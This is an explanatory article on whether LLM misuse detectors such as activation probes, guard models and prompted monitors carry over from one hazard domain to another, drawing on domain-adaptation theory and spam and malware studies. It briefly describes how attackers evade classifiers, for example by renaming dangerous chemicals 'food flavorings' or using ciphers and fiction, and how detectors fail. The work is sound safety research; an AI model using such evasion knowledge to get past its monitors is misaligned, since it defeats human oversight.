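# Whether misuse detectors transfer across hazard domains or only learn surface cues

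## What misuse detectors do and what transfer would mean

A misuse detector scores a message or conversation for whether the user is seeking help to cause harm. Companies that offer large language models to the public run these detectors alongside the model because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not stop determined users. A detector often covers a single hazard domain, meaning a field of possible harm with its own vocabulary and rules, such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

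Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. Flagged requests went to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the flagged requests were harmless. OpenAI added detectors for cyber abuse to GPT-5.6 and warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its next model might interrupt legitimate work. Google runs detectors for cyberattack requests on Gemini.

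Each new detector requires labelled examples, expert time and testing. Developers could avoid much of this work if a detector trained on one hazard also worked on another. It might do so if harmful requests share intent markers, which are signs of harmful purpose that could appear in any hazard, such as seeking to avoid detection or naming a victim. A detector would not transfer if it had learned only surface cues, which are words, phrasings or formats that go with harm in the training data but do not themselves make a request harmful. A decision rule based on surface cues is called a shortcut. It works on the training data but fails once the cue no longer goes with the label.

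### How the detectors work

The simplest design is a prompted language model. A developer gives a general-purpose model the conversation and a question such as "is this user seeking help with a cyberattack?", then uses the answer as the decision. To get a graded score, Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, ask the model to reply 1 or 0 and divide the probability it gives to 1 by the total probability it gives to 1 and 0. This design needs no training data, but it is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that checking every conversation with a model as capable as the one it monitors could double the running cost.

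A guard model is a separate language model trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a user's prompt or a model's response as safe or unsafe across 14 hazard categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial" (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026). WildGuard also detects whether the model refused (*ExpGuard*, 2026). Since every operator has its own rules, some developers try to train guard models that can adapt to different rules. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) built a guard model meant to work with lists of harms that were absent from its training.

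Anthropic's guard models for weapons, the Constitutional Classifiers, are trained on examples that language models generate from written rules about permitted and restricted content. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a training set of about 70,000 such prompts, half of them attempts to get information on building biological weapons. Some of the prompts were automatically converted into other languages, ciphers or known jailbreak templates (a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards).

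An activation probe is much smaller. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its layers. The probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In the plainest version the developer averages the activations over all tokens to get a vector x and computes

score = σ(w · x + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b to fit labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The guarded model has already computed the activations, so the extra cost is close to nothing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, against 8 billion for running a separate guard model of 4 billion parameters. Averaging has a drawback,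 which is that one harmful paragraph in a long document barely moves the mean. Many probes therefore take a maximum or a moving average over the tokens instead.

A cascade uses a detector that needs little compute to decide which messages go to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. The system passes messages that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model to decide. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use a single threshold, send everything above it to a guard model, and then combine the probe's score with the guard model's. On a month of Claude traffic, their probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

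The second stage examines only what the first stage flags, so it matters what the first stage responds to. OpenAI has described its first stage for biology as a fast classifier of whether content concerns biology at all. Such a detector is meant to respond to subject matter, so there is no reason to expect it to flag a request for ransomware.

### Error rates when harm is rare

These designs produce a score, except when a prompted model answers yes or no outright, and the developer chooses a threshold to turn the score into a decision. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, or at best leaves one unchanged, so the choice depends on which error is worse. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin", so a cybersecurity request had to look very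 clearly safe to get through. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

The reason for such a weighting is that when harmful messages are rare, even a low false-positive rate makes most flags wrong. If 1 message in 100,000 is harmful, ten million messages contain 100 harmful ones. A detector with a 90% true-positive rate catches 90 of them, but with a 0.1% false-positive rate it also flags about 10,000 harmless messages. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. To make half the flags correct at the same true-positive rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. The 1 in 100,000 rate is hypothetical, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of production traffic.

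Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC can hide poor performance at low false-positive rates. Suppose 1% of harmless messages come from security professionals whose questions score above every real attack, while all other harmless messages score below every attack. The AUROC is then 0.99, but the detector catches no attacks at any threshold with a false-positive rate under 1%.

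For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a variant that covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and stretches out the low end of that scale. Martin and Roger use it for their strongest classifiers. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate alongside the AUROC. Even 1% is loose, since it would mean 100,000 false alarms in the calculation above.

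A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless messages it is tested on. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts. At the same threshold, it flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. A typical hard negative asks how the attackers in the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the company's software. A test without such examples gives little evidence of how often the detector will wrongly flag people who work in the field.

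### What a detector might have learned

Training rewards any rule that separates harmful examples from harmless ones. A detector could have learned the hazard's vocabulary, so that "exploit", "payload" and "privilege escalation" raise the score no matter who uses them. It would then flag security teachers and miss an attacker who presented the request as a story. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a small, fast guard model, lists both sensitivity to harmless trigger words and weakness against role-played harmful requests as future work.

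The detector could instead have learned the form of the training data. Harmful and harmless examples often come from different sources. If paid attackers wrote the harmful ones and ordinary users wrote the harmless ones, length, politeness or phrasing may distinguish the two sets regardless of harm. Developers can remove part of this cue. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate both the short attacks and the short hard negatives, so source is less useful for telling those two sets apart. The remaining harmless examples, though, include traffic from Google's own products.

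The hopeful possibility is that the detector has learned intent markers. The table shows what we would expect under each of the three possibilities.

| What the detector learned | Harmless text that uses hazard words | Harmful text that avoids them | A new hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard's vocabulary | False alarm | Miss | Miss, except where the two hazards share words |
| The form of the training data | False alarm only if the text is written like the harmful examples | Flag only if the text is written like the harmful examples | Works if the new data have the same form, fails if they do not |
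| Intent markers | No alarm | Flag, if the purpose still shows | Flag, if the purpose shows in the same ways |

The last column shows how a transfer test can mislead. If the same generator produced both the cyberattack data and the chemical weapons data, a detector trained on one could score very well on the other by learning only the generator's style. Success on a new hazard is evidence that the detector uses intent markers only if the form has also changed, or if harmful and harmless examples share the same form. A real detector may well rely on all three kinds of signal at once, in which case it is useful to measure how much of its accuracy remains when one of them is removed.

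Intent markers are also of limited use because some requests contain none. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Writing an exploit or moving from one compromised machine to the next falls under high-risk dual use, since professionals do both in authorised tests. The legitimate case differs from the criminal one in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and the text of the request may show neither. Anthropic responded by blocking most of these activities for Fable 5, regardless of purpose. The same difficulty arises in biology, where skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

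Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the rule the detector is meant to apply. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so biology vocabulary was a good guide to what the classifier should block. In August 2026 the company narrowed the rule to allow harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in testing. The hazard was the same as in June, but biology vocabulary was now much weaker evidence that a request broke the rule.

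### New data, new disguises, new hazards

Researchers say that a detector "generalises" when it passes any of several different tests. The mildest test uses a new dataset with the same hazard and kind of request, but with examples that other people collected or another program generated. A detector that had learned the form of its training data would fail this test, while one that had learned the hazard's vocabulary could do well.

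In a new attack style, the hazard stays the same but the form of the request changes. A user who wants malware might ask for it through a cipher, a piece of fiction or a series of innocent-looking steps. Such attacks are hard to catch for a detector that depends on vocabulary. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found attackers who had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which removes the telling words from the answer.

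Testing a detector on a new hazard means changing the subject, for example from cyberattacks to chemical weapons or fraud. Only this test bears directly on whether one detector can replace several. Every test set Kramár and colleagues use differs from their training data, some drastically, but all the attacks in their main experiments are cyberattacks. David and Fomin train on 12 of 13 collections of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat, and test on the one left out. That collection can differ in source, attack style and subject at once, so it is unclear which change caused any drop in accuracy. Martin and Roger use "cross-domain" even more broadly, to include moving from users who seek harm to AI agents that take dangerous actions nobody requested.

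Transfer to a new hazard is not always desirable. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier excludes fraud and scams that involve no malware, some of which other classifiers may handle. If it flagged them, it would be responding to harmful intent, but the flags would be errors under its own rules. Martin and Roger observed similar behaviour in a model they had trained to answer whether a conversation concerned a cyberattack, which began to answer yes for chemical harm and misinformation as well. They class this as a failure, which it is for a detector with a narrow scope, but a developer who wants a general misuse detector might welcome it.

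### Good ranking and a working threshold

A detector can still rank harmful requests above harmless ones on a new hazard but be useless at its old threshold. Suppose cyberattack requests score around 0.95, harmless security questions score around 0.3, and the developer flags everything above 0.9. On chemical weapons, the same detector might give harmful requests 0.6 and harmless ones 0.1. Its AUROC would be perfect in both domains, but it would flag nothing on chemical weapons. David and Fomin describe the improvement they found as better ranking, not recalibration, which means matching scores to the right cut-off.

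The two faults need different repairs. If the detector still ranks harmful messages above harmless ones, the developer can move the threshold. Setting the false-positive rate takes only harmless messages from the new domain, which ordinary traffic supplies. Estimating a rate of 0.1% precisely takes many thousands of them, since a thousand would yield one false alarm on average. Measuring how many attacks the detector catches at the new threshold takes harmful examples, which are scarce for a hazard that nobody has collected data on. If the ranking has collapsed, no threshold will work, and the developer has to retrain or replace the detector.

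## What theory predicts when a detector meets a new domain

A detector trained on cyberattack requests and applied to requests about chemical weapons faces a distribution shift, meaning any difference between the training data and the data it is used on. Theory identifies what has to stay the same for transfer to work, and developers can check some of those conditions in advance. However, no theorem settles whether a particular detector will still work after such a shift.

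### Three kinds of shift

Each message x has a label y, harmful or harmless. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts shifts by which part of the relationship between x and y changes.

In covariate shift, the mix of messages, P(x), changes, but the chance that any given message is harmful, P(y|x), stays the same. This happens if a company launches a coding tool and its traffic fills with long pasted programs. A request for ransomware is as harmful as before, but the detector now receives many kinds of message that were rare in training.

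In prior shift, the share of harmful messages, P(y), changes, but harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before. After a widely reported ransomware attack, ten times as many people might ask for malware, in the same words as earlier users. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give a medical parallel in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, where a cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than in an ordinary month. After such an increase, a misuse detector still ranks messages correctly, but its scores understate the probability that a message is harmful.

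Concept drift occurs when different messages come to count as harmful, or when the relationship between messages' features and harm changes. For example, Anthropic caused concept drift when it narrowed its biology rule in August 2026. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who prefer the name "concept shift", consider it the hardest of the three.

A misuse detector that moves to a new hazard usually faces all three kinds of shift at once, since the vocabulary, the rate of harm and the rule can all differ. Moreno-Torres and colleagues do not cover such combinations, which they considered rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. They also note that adversaries in spam filtering and fraud detection can cause any kind of shift.

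Prior shift on its own is fairly easy to handle. Lipton and colleagues estimate the new rate of harm without any labels from the new domain. With two classes, their method reduces to

harm rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

Suppose a detector has a 90% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and flags 0.28% of this month's traffic. The formula gives a harm rate of about 0.2%. This estimate is reliable only if the detector's two error rates haven't changed, and nobody knows whether that holds for a new hazard. When harm is rare, even a small change in the false-positive rate can cause a large error. If 1 message in 100,000 is harmful and the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, the estimate is about twelve times the true rate.

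### A limit on the error in the new domain

The best-known result on transfer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Fix a family of detectors, such as all linear probes on one layer of a model. For every detector in the family,

error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½d + λ,

plus a small allowance for estimating d from a finite sample.

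The first term is the share of old-domain messages that the detector gets wrong. The distance d depends on how often pairs of detectors in the family disagree in each domain. Half of d is the largest difference between the two domains in any pair's disagreement rate, so half of d lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single detector in the family can achieve when its error rates in the two domains are added together.

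In the proof, a detector can be wrong in the new domain only where the best joint detector is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the new domain exceeds the rate in the old one by at most ½d. In the old domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and ½d gives the three terms.

Developers can estimate the distance without knowing which messages are harmful. They label every old message 0 and every new message 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. If it does no better than chance, the distance is small for that family of detectors. With two different hazards, the classifier would probably be almost perfect, since terms like "nerve agent" and "privilege escalation" show which domain a message comes from. Half of d would then be close to 1, and the bound would not rule out the detector being wrong about every new message.

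A detector may transfer well even when the bound allows it to fail. Ben-David and colleagues found their bound just as loose for classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. When they trained on book or DVD reviews and tested on clothing reviews, the distance alone came to well over ½. They still expected that a single classifier could work well for all products, because words of praise are mostly the same across them. Classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing, so the distance was useful for comparing training sets. A developer could use it in the same way to choose which existing hazard dataset to borrow from.

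A small λ means that one rule works well in both domains, but training on the old domain may settle on a different rule that fits the old data equally well. For example, a vocabulary rule and an intent rule might agree on nearly every cyberattack request but disagree on chemical weapons requests. Such pairs of rules make d large.

A further problem for misuse detection is that "error" here means the share of all messages classified wrongly. If 1 message in 100,000 is harmful in both domains, a detector that never flags anything has an error of 0.001% in each. Its source error and λ are then both tiny, but the detector catches no attacks. The bound is informative about missed attacks only for test sets in which harmful messages are common.

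Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how to weight plentiful old labels against a few new ones. The best weighting depends on the distance between the domains, the complexity of the classifier family and the number of examples from each domain. In an illustration with settings close to their review data, the old data stopped helping once about 3,130 labelled examples from the new domain were available, because the bias it introduced outweighed any benefit from having more data. That figure comes from a simplified bound for linear classifiers on word counts, so it doesn't show how many examples a guard model needs. The finding that old data can stop helping once there is enough new data is more likely to carry over.

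### Two labelling rules that disagree

The labelling rules that Martin and Roger published with their chemical and cyber datasets show how λ could be large.

Their chemical rule is based mostly on topic. It flags any conversation about a Schedule 1 chemical (one on the most tightly controlled list in the Chemical Weapons Convention) that covers acquisition, production, formulation, or weaponisation and delivery. It makes no exception for teachers, treaty inspectors or people who work on protective equipment. The rule also covers evading export controls and suppliers' screening, and that part resembles an intent marker.

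The cyber rule depends on authorisation and purpose. It blocks requests that aim to harm systems or people, and allows learning, defence and authorised work. Signs favouring blocking include a named victim, no mention of permission, an interest in avoiding detection and a demand for complete exploit code. Signs favouring allowing include phrases such as "my system" and references to a client's penetration test. The rule blocks a bare request for hacking tools but allows a question about which tools security professionals use.

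A student taking a course on arms control might ask how states have produced a particular nerve agent. The conversation is harmful under the chemical rule, but a detector that had learned the cyber rule perfectly would not flag it, because its purpose is educational. If a quarter of the conversations that the chemical rule covers showed no harmful purpose, a detector that relied on intent would miss that quarter, however accurately it identified intent.

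The size of λ depends on the family of detectors. A large language model can represent the rule "flag the listed chemical topics, and judge everything else by its purpose", which is right in both domains. For such a family λ may be close to 0, but a model cannot learn the chemical half of the rule from cyberattack data. Any hope of transfer depends on features that mean the same thing in every hazard domain, but a detector restricted to those features cannot represent the combined rule, so λ is large.

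When a new domain needs a new rule, the developer can write that rule into a language model's prompt. A probe has no prompt of its own, so it can only apply whatever rule its training labels imply.

The two rules probably disagree less in Martin and Roger's data than they would in real traffic, because the researchers told the model that generated the conversations to avoid grey areas, which would include a student with an innocent reason to ask about nerve agents. Developers also cannot easily measure λ. Ben-David and colleagues point out that estimating it takes labelled data from the new domain, and that anyone with enough of that data would not need to transfer a detector.

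### Why training favours shortcuts

Even when one rule works for both hazards, a detector may not learn it in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position. Shape, position and size each separated the training pictures, so the data gave no indication that shape was the intended rule.

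The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. A misuse detector could similarly learn to recognise the source of its training examples and rely on how common misuse was in each source.

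Part of the explanation is how classifiers are trained. They usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. If the word "exploit" already makes a detector 99% sure about a harmful message, the penalty for that message is close to zero, and the message has little influence on the next update. The message may also contain a clear intent marker, but using it would barely reduce the penalty. Only messages where the word is missing or misleading still push the detector towards intent. Geirhos and colleagues add that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is itself biased towards simple functions.

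More data from the same source does not help much, since the new examples contain the same cue. Deleting the cue may not help either. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not fix this, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Similarly, if a developer removes the word "exploit" from the training data, the detector may rely on "payload" instead.

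Most of this evidence concerns image networks, and all of it dates from 2020 or earlier. The language models behind today's detectors are far stronger, and they may already represent a user's purpose in a form that a small classifier can easily detect. If so, intent could also be an easy cue. The argument supports the claim that networks tend to learn whichever cue is easiest, but it doesn't show that the easiest cue is always vocabulary.

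### A worked example

A shortcut can fail on a new hazard even though the detector still has useful information. Suppose a detector uses just two features, a word and an intent marker such as a wish to avoid detection. In the old hazard, the word occurs in 95% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones, and the intent marker occurs in 80% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones. Half of all messages are harmful, and the two features are independent within each class.

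A naive Bayes classifier adds up the evidence from each feature to get a score. The word contributes ln(0.95/0.02) = 3.86 if present and ln(0.05/0.98) = −2.98 if absent. The intent marker contributes ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 if present and ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56 if absent. The detector flags a message if the score is above 0, which corresponds to a probability of harm above 50%.

In the new hazard, the word never occurs, and the intent marker is as common in each class as before. The table gives the share of messages with each combination of features.

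| Word | Intent marker | Score | Old hazard: harmful | Old hazard: harmless | New hazard: harmful | New hazard: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6.63 | 76% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 2.30 | 19% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| No | Yes | −0.20 | 4% | 4.9% | 80% | 5% |
| No | No | −4.53 | 1% | 93.1% | 20% | 95% |

On the old hazard, the detector flags a message exactly when it contains the word, so its true-positive rate is 95% and its false-positive rate is 2%. The intent marker changes the scores but never a decision, so someone who saw only the decisions could not tell this detector from one that used the word alone.

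On the new hazard, a harmful message with the intent marker scores 2.77 − 2.98, or about −0.2, so the detector misses it. Harmful messages without the marker score even lower. Detection falls from 95% to zero because the detector still counts the absence of the word as strong evidence that a message is harmless. That was correct for the training hazard, say cyberattacks, but the word's absence is irrelevant to a new hazard such as chemical weapons.

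The ranking degrades much less. The AUROC falls only from 0.99 to about 0.88, because most harmful messages still score above most harmless ones. If the developer lowers the threshold to −1, the detector catches 80% of harmful messages at a false-positive rate of 5%. A detector that used only the word would give every message in the new hazard the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5 and no threshold would separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

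Harm is so rare in real traffic that a 5% false-positive rate would still produce far more false alarms than correct flags. The example also assumes that the intent marker separates harmful from harmless messages equally well in both hazards. If harmless experts in the new field used it in 30% of their messages, the same threshold would produce a 30% false-positive rate, and the AUROC would drop to 0.75.

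### Reweighting the old examples

Domain adaptation methods use data from one domain to build a classifier for another domain that has few or no labels. One of the oldest is importance weighting, which Lipton and colleagues trace to Shimodaira in 2000. It weights the old examples so that together they resemble data from the new domain.

The developer collects unlabelled messages from the new domain and trains a classifier to tell them from the old ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, an old message that it scores as 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one that it scores as 20% likely to be new gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Each weight estimates q(x)/p(x), the message's frequency in the new domain divided by its frequency in the old one. The developer then retrains the detector, multiplying the penalty on each old example by its weight.

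The method cannot make up for gaps in the old data. If no old message mentions nerve agents, it has no relevant examples to weight more heavily. If only three messages are about something similar, those three may dominate the training.

The guarantees that *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes for importance weighting also assume covariate shift, meaning that P(y|x) is the same in both domains. The worked example breaks this condition, because a message with the intent marker but without the word is harmful 45% of the time in the old hazard and 94% of the time in the new one. Reweighting would give such messages more weight, but only 45% of them would be labeled harmful, so the retrained detector would still let them through.

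### Making the domains look alike

Dropping the word would fix the worked example. The intent marker scores 2.77, so a detector that used only this marker would catch 80% of harmful messages in either hazard at the original threshold of 0. Domain-adversarial training tries to find such features automatically. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed it from Ben-David's theory in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*.

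1. A network called the feature extractor turns each message into a list of numbers. The developer feeds it labelled messages from the old hazard and unlabelled messages from the new one.
2. A label predictor uses these numbers to classify the old messages as harmful or harmless. Its errors train both the predictor and the extractor in the usual way.
3. A domain classifier uses the same numbers to guess which hazard each message came from. Its errors train it to guess better.
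4. On the way back from the domain classifier to the extractor, the training signal changes sign. The extractor therefore adjusts its numbers to make the domain harder to guess, while the label predictor pushes it to keep harmful and harmless messages apart.

After training, the developer discards the domain classifier and uses the label predictor on the new hazard. If the method works, the extractor no longer detects the telltale word but still detects the intent marker. The method reduces two terms of the bound, the source error and the distance d, but does not keep λ small. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that low error in the new domain requires some classifier to do well on both domains.

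*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows why this omission matters. Its main result applies when harm is more common in one domain than in the other. This is likely for misuse detectors, because about half of a training set may be harmful, while almost none of the unlabelled traffic is.

In the two-feature example, half of the old training set is harmful, and the intent marker appears in 42.5% of its messages. If only 1% of the new messages are harmful, the marker appears in 5.75% of them. This difference helps the domain classifier tell the two sets apart, so adversarial training pushes the extractor to suppress the marker, which is the signal the method was supposed to preserve.

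If the features match perfectly, the detector must flag the same share of messages in both domains. When the true shares are 50% and 1%, the two error rates must then add up to at least 49 percentage points. A detector that was accurate on the training set would flag about half of the new traffic. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit that also covers imperfect matching:

old error + new error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)².

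Here D_labels measures how much the rate of harm differs between the domains, and D_features measures how much the extracted features differ. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The limit applies when D_labels is at least as large as D_features, and it rises as the features match more closely. It is not tight. For harm rates of 50% and 1% with perfectly matched features, it implies a combined error of at least about 14%, while direct counting gives a minimum of 49%.

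The method can fail even when harm is equally common in both domains. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which old messages lie between −1 and 0 on a line, with the harmful ones above −½, and new messages lie between 1 and 2, with the harmful ones below 1½. The rule "flag everything between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both domains. Suppose the extractor moves the old messages up by 1 and the new ones down by 1. Both sets then fill the stretch from 0 to 1 and are indistinguishable, but the upper half is harmful in the old domain and the lower half in the new. Any detector that is right about a point in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so the two errors always add up to 100%, and matching has raised λ from 0 to 1. For a misuse detector, this would mean lining up requests for malware with innocent chemistry questions. Developers could not detect this mismatch during training without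 harm labels from the new domain.

Some evidence suggests that λ also rises in practice. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites measurements in which the best joint error was much higher with domain-adversarial features than with features from an ordinary pre-trained image network.

A developer can remove one cause of failure by resampling the old data until its rate of harm matches the new domain's. This requires an estimate of the new rate, and Lipton and colleagues' formula for estimating it works only if the detector's error rates are the same in both domains. Experts could instead label a random sample from the new domain, but when harm is rare they would need to read many messages to find any harmful ones.

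Zhao and colleagues also tested their prediction on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits with different digit frequencies. With domain-adversarial training, accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the old one kept rising. A developer with no labelled examples from the new collection could have measured only the rising accuracy on the old one.

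## What spam, fraud and malware filtering found about transfer

Developers have run spam filters, payment-fraud detectors and malware classifiers for more than twenty years, and have often moved them to new mailboxes, countries and time periods. Researchers often have labels for both the old and new data, so they can measure drops in performance that theory can only bound. Many of these drops were large, even though each detector was still applied to the same kind of harm.

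### Spam filters on other people's mail

Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *A review of spam email detection*, trained four filters on each of five public email collections from 2000 to 2010, then tested every filter on all five. Each filter paired one of two ways of counting words with one of two standard classifiers, naive Bayes or a linear support vector machine (SVM), which draws a straight boundary between the classes. The table shows the accuracy of naive Bayes with counts that give less weight to words found in many emails.

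| Trained on | Ling-Spam | SpamAssassin | Enron-Spam | TREC07 | CSDMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam (2000) | 99% | 75% | 82% | 75% | 75% |
| SpamAssassin (2002–2006) | 87% | 97% | 76% | 76% | 89% |
| Enron-Spam (2006) | 92% | 64% | 98% | 82% | 71% |
| TREC07 (2007) | 94% | 84% | 84% | 97% | 86% |
| CSDMC (2010) | 51% | 94% | 72% | 77% | 96% |

The worst result came from training on CSDMC and testing on Ling-Spam. Most of Ling-Spam is legitimate, so a filter that passed every message would have had 83% accuracy. The CSDMC filter caught about 89% of the spam but also flagged 56% of the legitimate mail. That mail comes from a mailing list for linguists and includes job postings and software announcements, which probably share much of their wording with advertising. Hard negatives of this kind were absent from the filter's training data. With plain word counts, accuracy on the same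 pair fell to 33%.

The source of the mail seems to have affected transfer more than its age did. SpamAssassin and CSDMC are at least four years apart, but both contain messages from public forums. An SVM trained on CSDMC classified 99% of SpamAssassin correctly, and one trained on SpamAssassin classified 92% of CSDMC correctly. Enron-Spam and TREC07 are only a year apart, but Enron-Spam holds the mail of a few Enron employees and TREC07 holds all the mail of a single server. SVMs trained on one and tested on the other scored 78% in one direction and 57% in the other. Duplicate messages could explain some of the high accuracy between SpamAssassin and CSDMC, since the researchers removed known overlap only from Enron-Spam.

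The SVM trained on TREC07 still caught 97% of a sample of English-language spam from 2018, compared with 86% of a sample from 2010. Those two samples contain no legitimate mail, so they can't be used to measure false positives. The same filter flagged 73% of the legitimate messages in Enron-Spam, so its high catch rates on newer spam may only reflect a tendency to flag most mail.

The pattern is consistent with a filter that has learned the wording typical of one mail source, much as a misuse detector might learn the form of its training data. All these filters work from word frequencies, so the drops may be larger or smaller for detectors built on language models.

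### How random splits inflate results

Most published spam results come from splitting one collection at random into training and test data. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this practice inflates the scores of malware classifiers. It retested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Its main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and precision (the share of flags that are correct). A perfect classifier scores 1.

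The Android malware detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 when apps were split randomly into training and test sets. Their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. Malware comes in families of close relatives, and a random split puts members of almost every family in both sets. In real use, new families appear after training.

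A subtler error arises when the malicious and harmless apps come from different periods. A classifier can then learn to tell an app's age, for instance from calls to functions that Android added only recently. In a test with this flaw, MaMaDroid scored 0.65, about twice its score in the realistic test. Misuse datasets could have the same flaw if, for example, a language model wrote all the harmful prompts this year and the harmless ones came from last year's traffic.

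An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decline altogether. With the data in realistic time order but 90% malware in both the training and test sets, MaMaDroid scored 0.96, only slightly above the 0.95 that a program flagging every app would score. Many misuse test sets are half harmful, which is less extreme but still far from real traffic.

These results measure the effect of time within a single archive of apps, whereas the spam results combine the effects of time and source. Testing a misuse detector on a random tenth of its own synthetic prompts measures neither effect. Retraining may not fully solve the problem, since the extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even when developers retrain them.

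### Training on disguised malware

A natural response to evasion is to add disguised examples to the training data. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested this on Windows programs in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*. They trained one set of classifiers on two standard datasets, EMBER and BODMAS, and a second set on those two plus ERMDS, a collection of about 106,000 files that includes malware obfuscated by methods such as compressing the program or rewriting its code. Every classifier used features of the file itself, such as its headers, imported functions and text strings.

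The table shows results for one type of classifier, a set of decision trees called LightGBM, which uses 384 features. True-positive rates are measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Test data | AUROC without ERMDS in training | AUROC with ERMDS | True-positive rate without | True-positive rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of its own training mix | 0.998 | 0.998 | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| TRITIUM, natural threats from 2022 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 96.3% | 96.0% |
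| INFERNO, tools for simulated attacks | 0.977 | 0.984 | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| SOREL-20M, files from 2017 to 2019 | 0.949 | 0.654 | 35.5% | 6.0% |
| ERMDS, obfuscated files | 0.550 | – | 9.4% | – |

When trained without obfuscated examples, the classifier ranked the ERMDS files little better than chance. Adding such examples probably fixed this, because the second classifier was tested on data that included ERMDS files and could hardly have scored 0.998 overall if it still ranked them near chance. Vieira and colleagues give no separate score for the ERMDS files, so the size of the gain is unknown.

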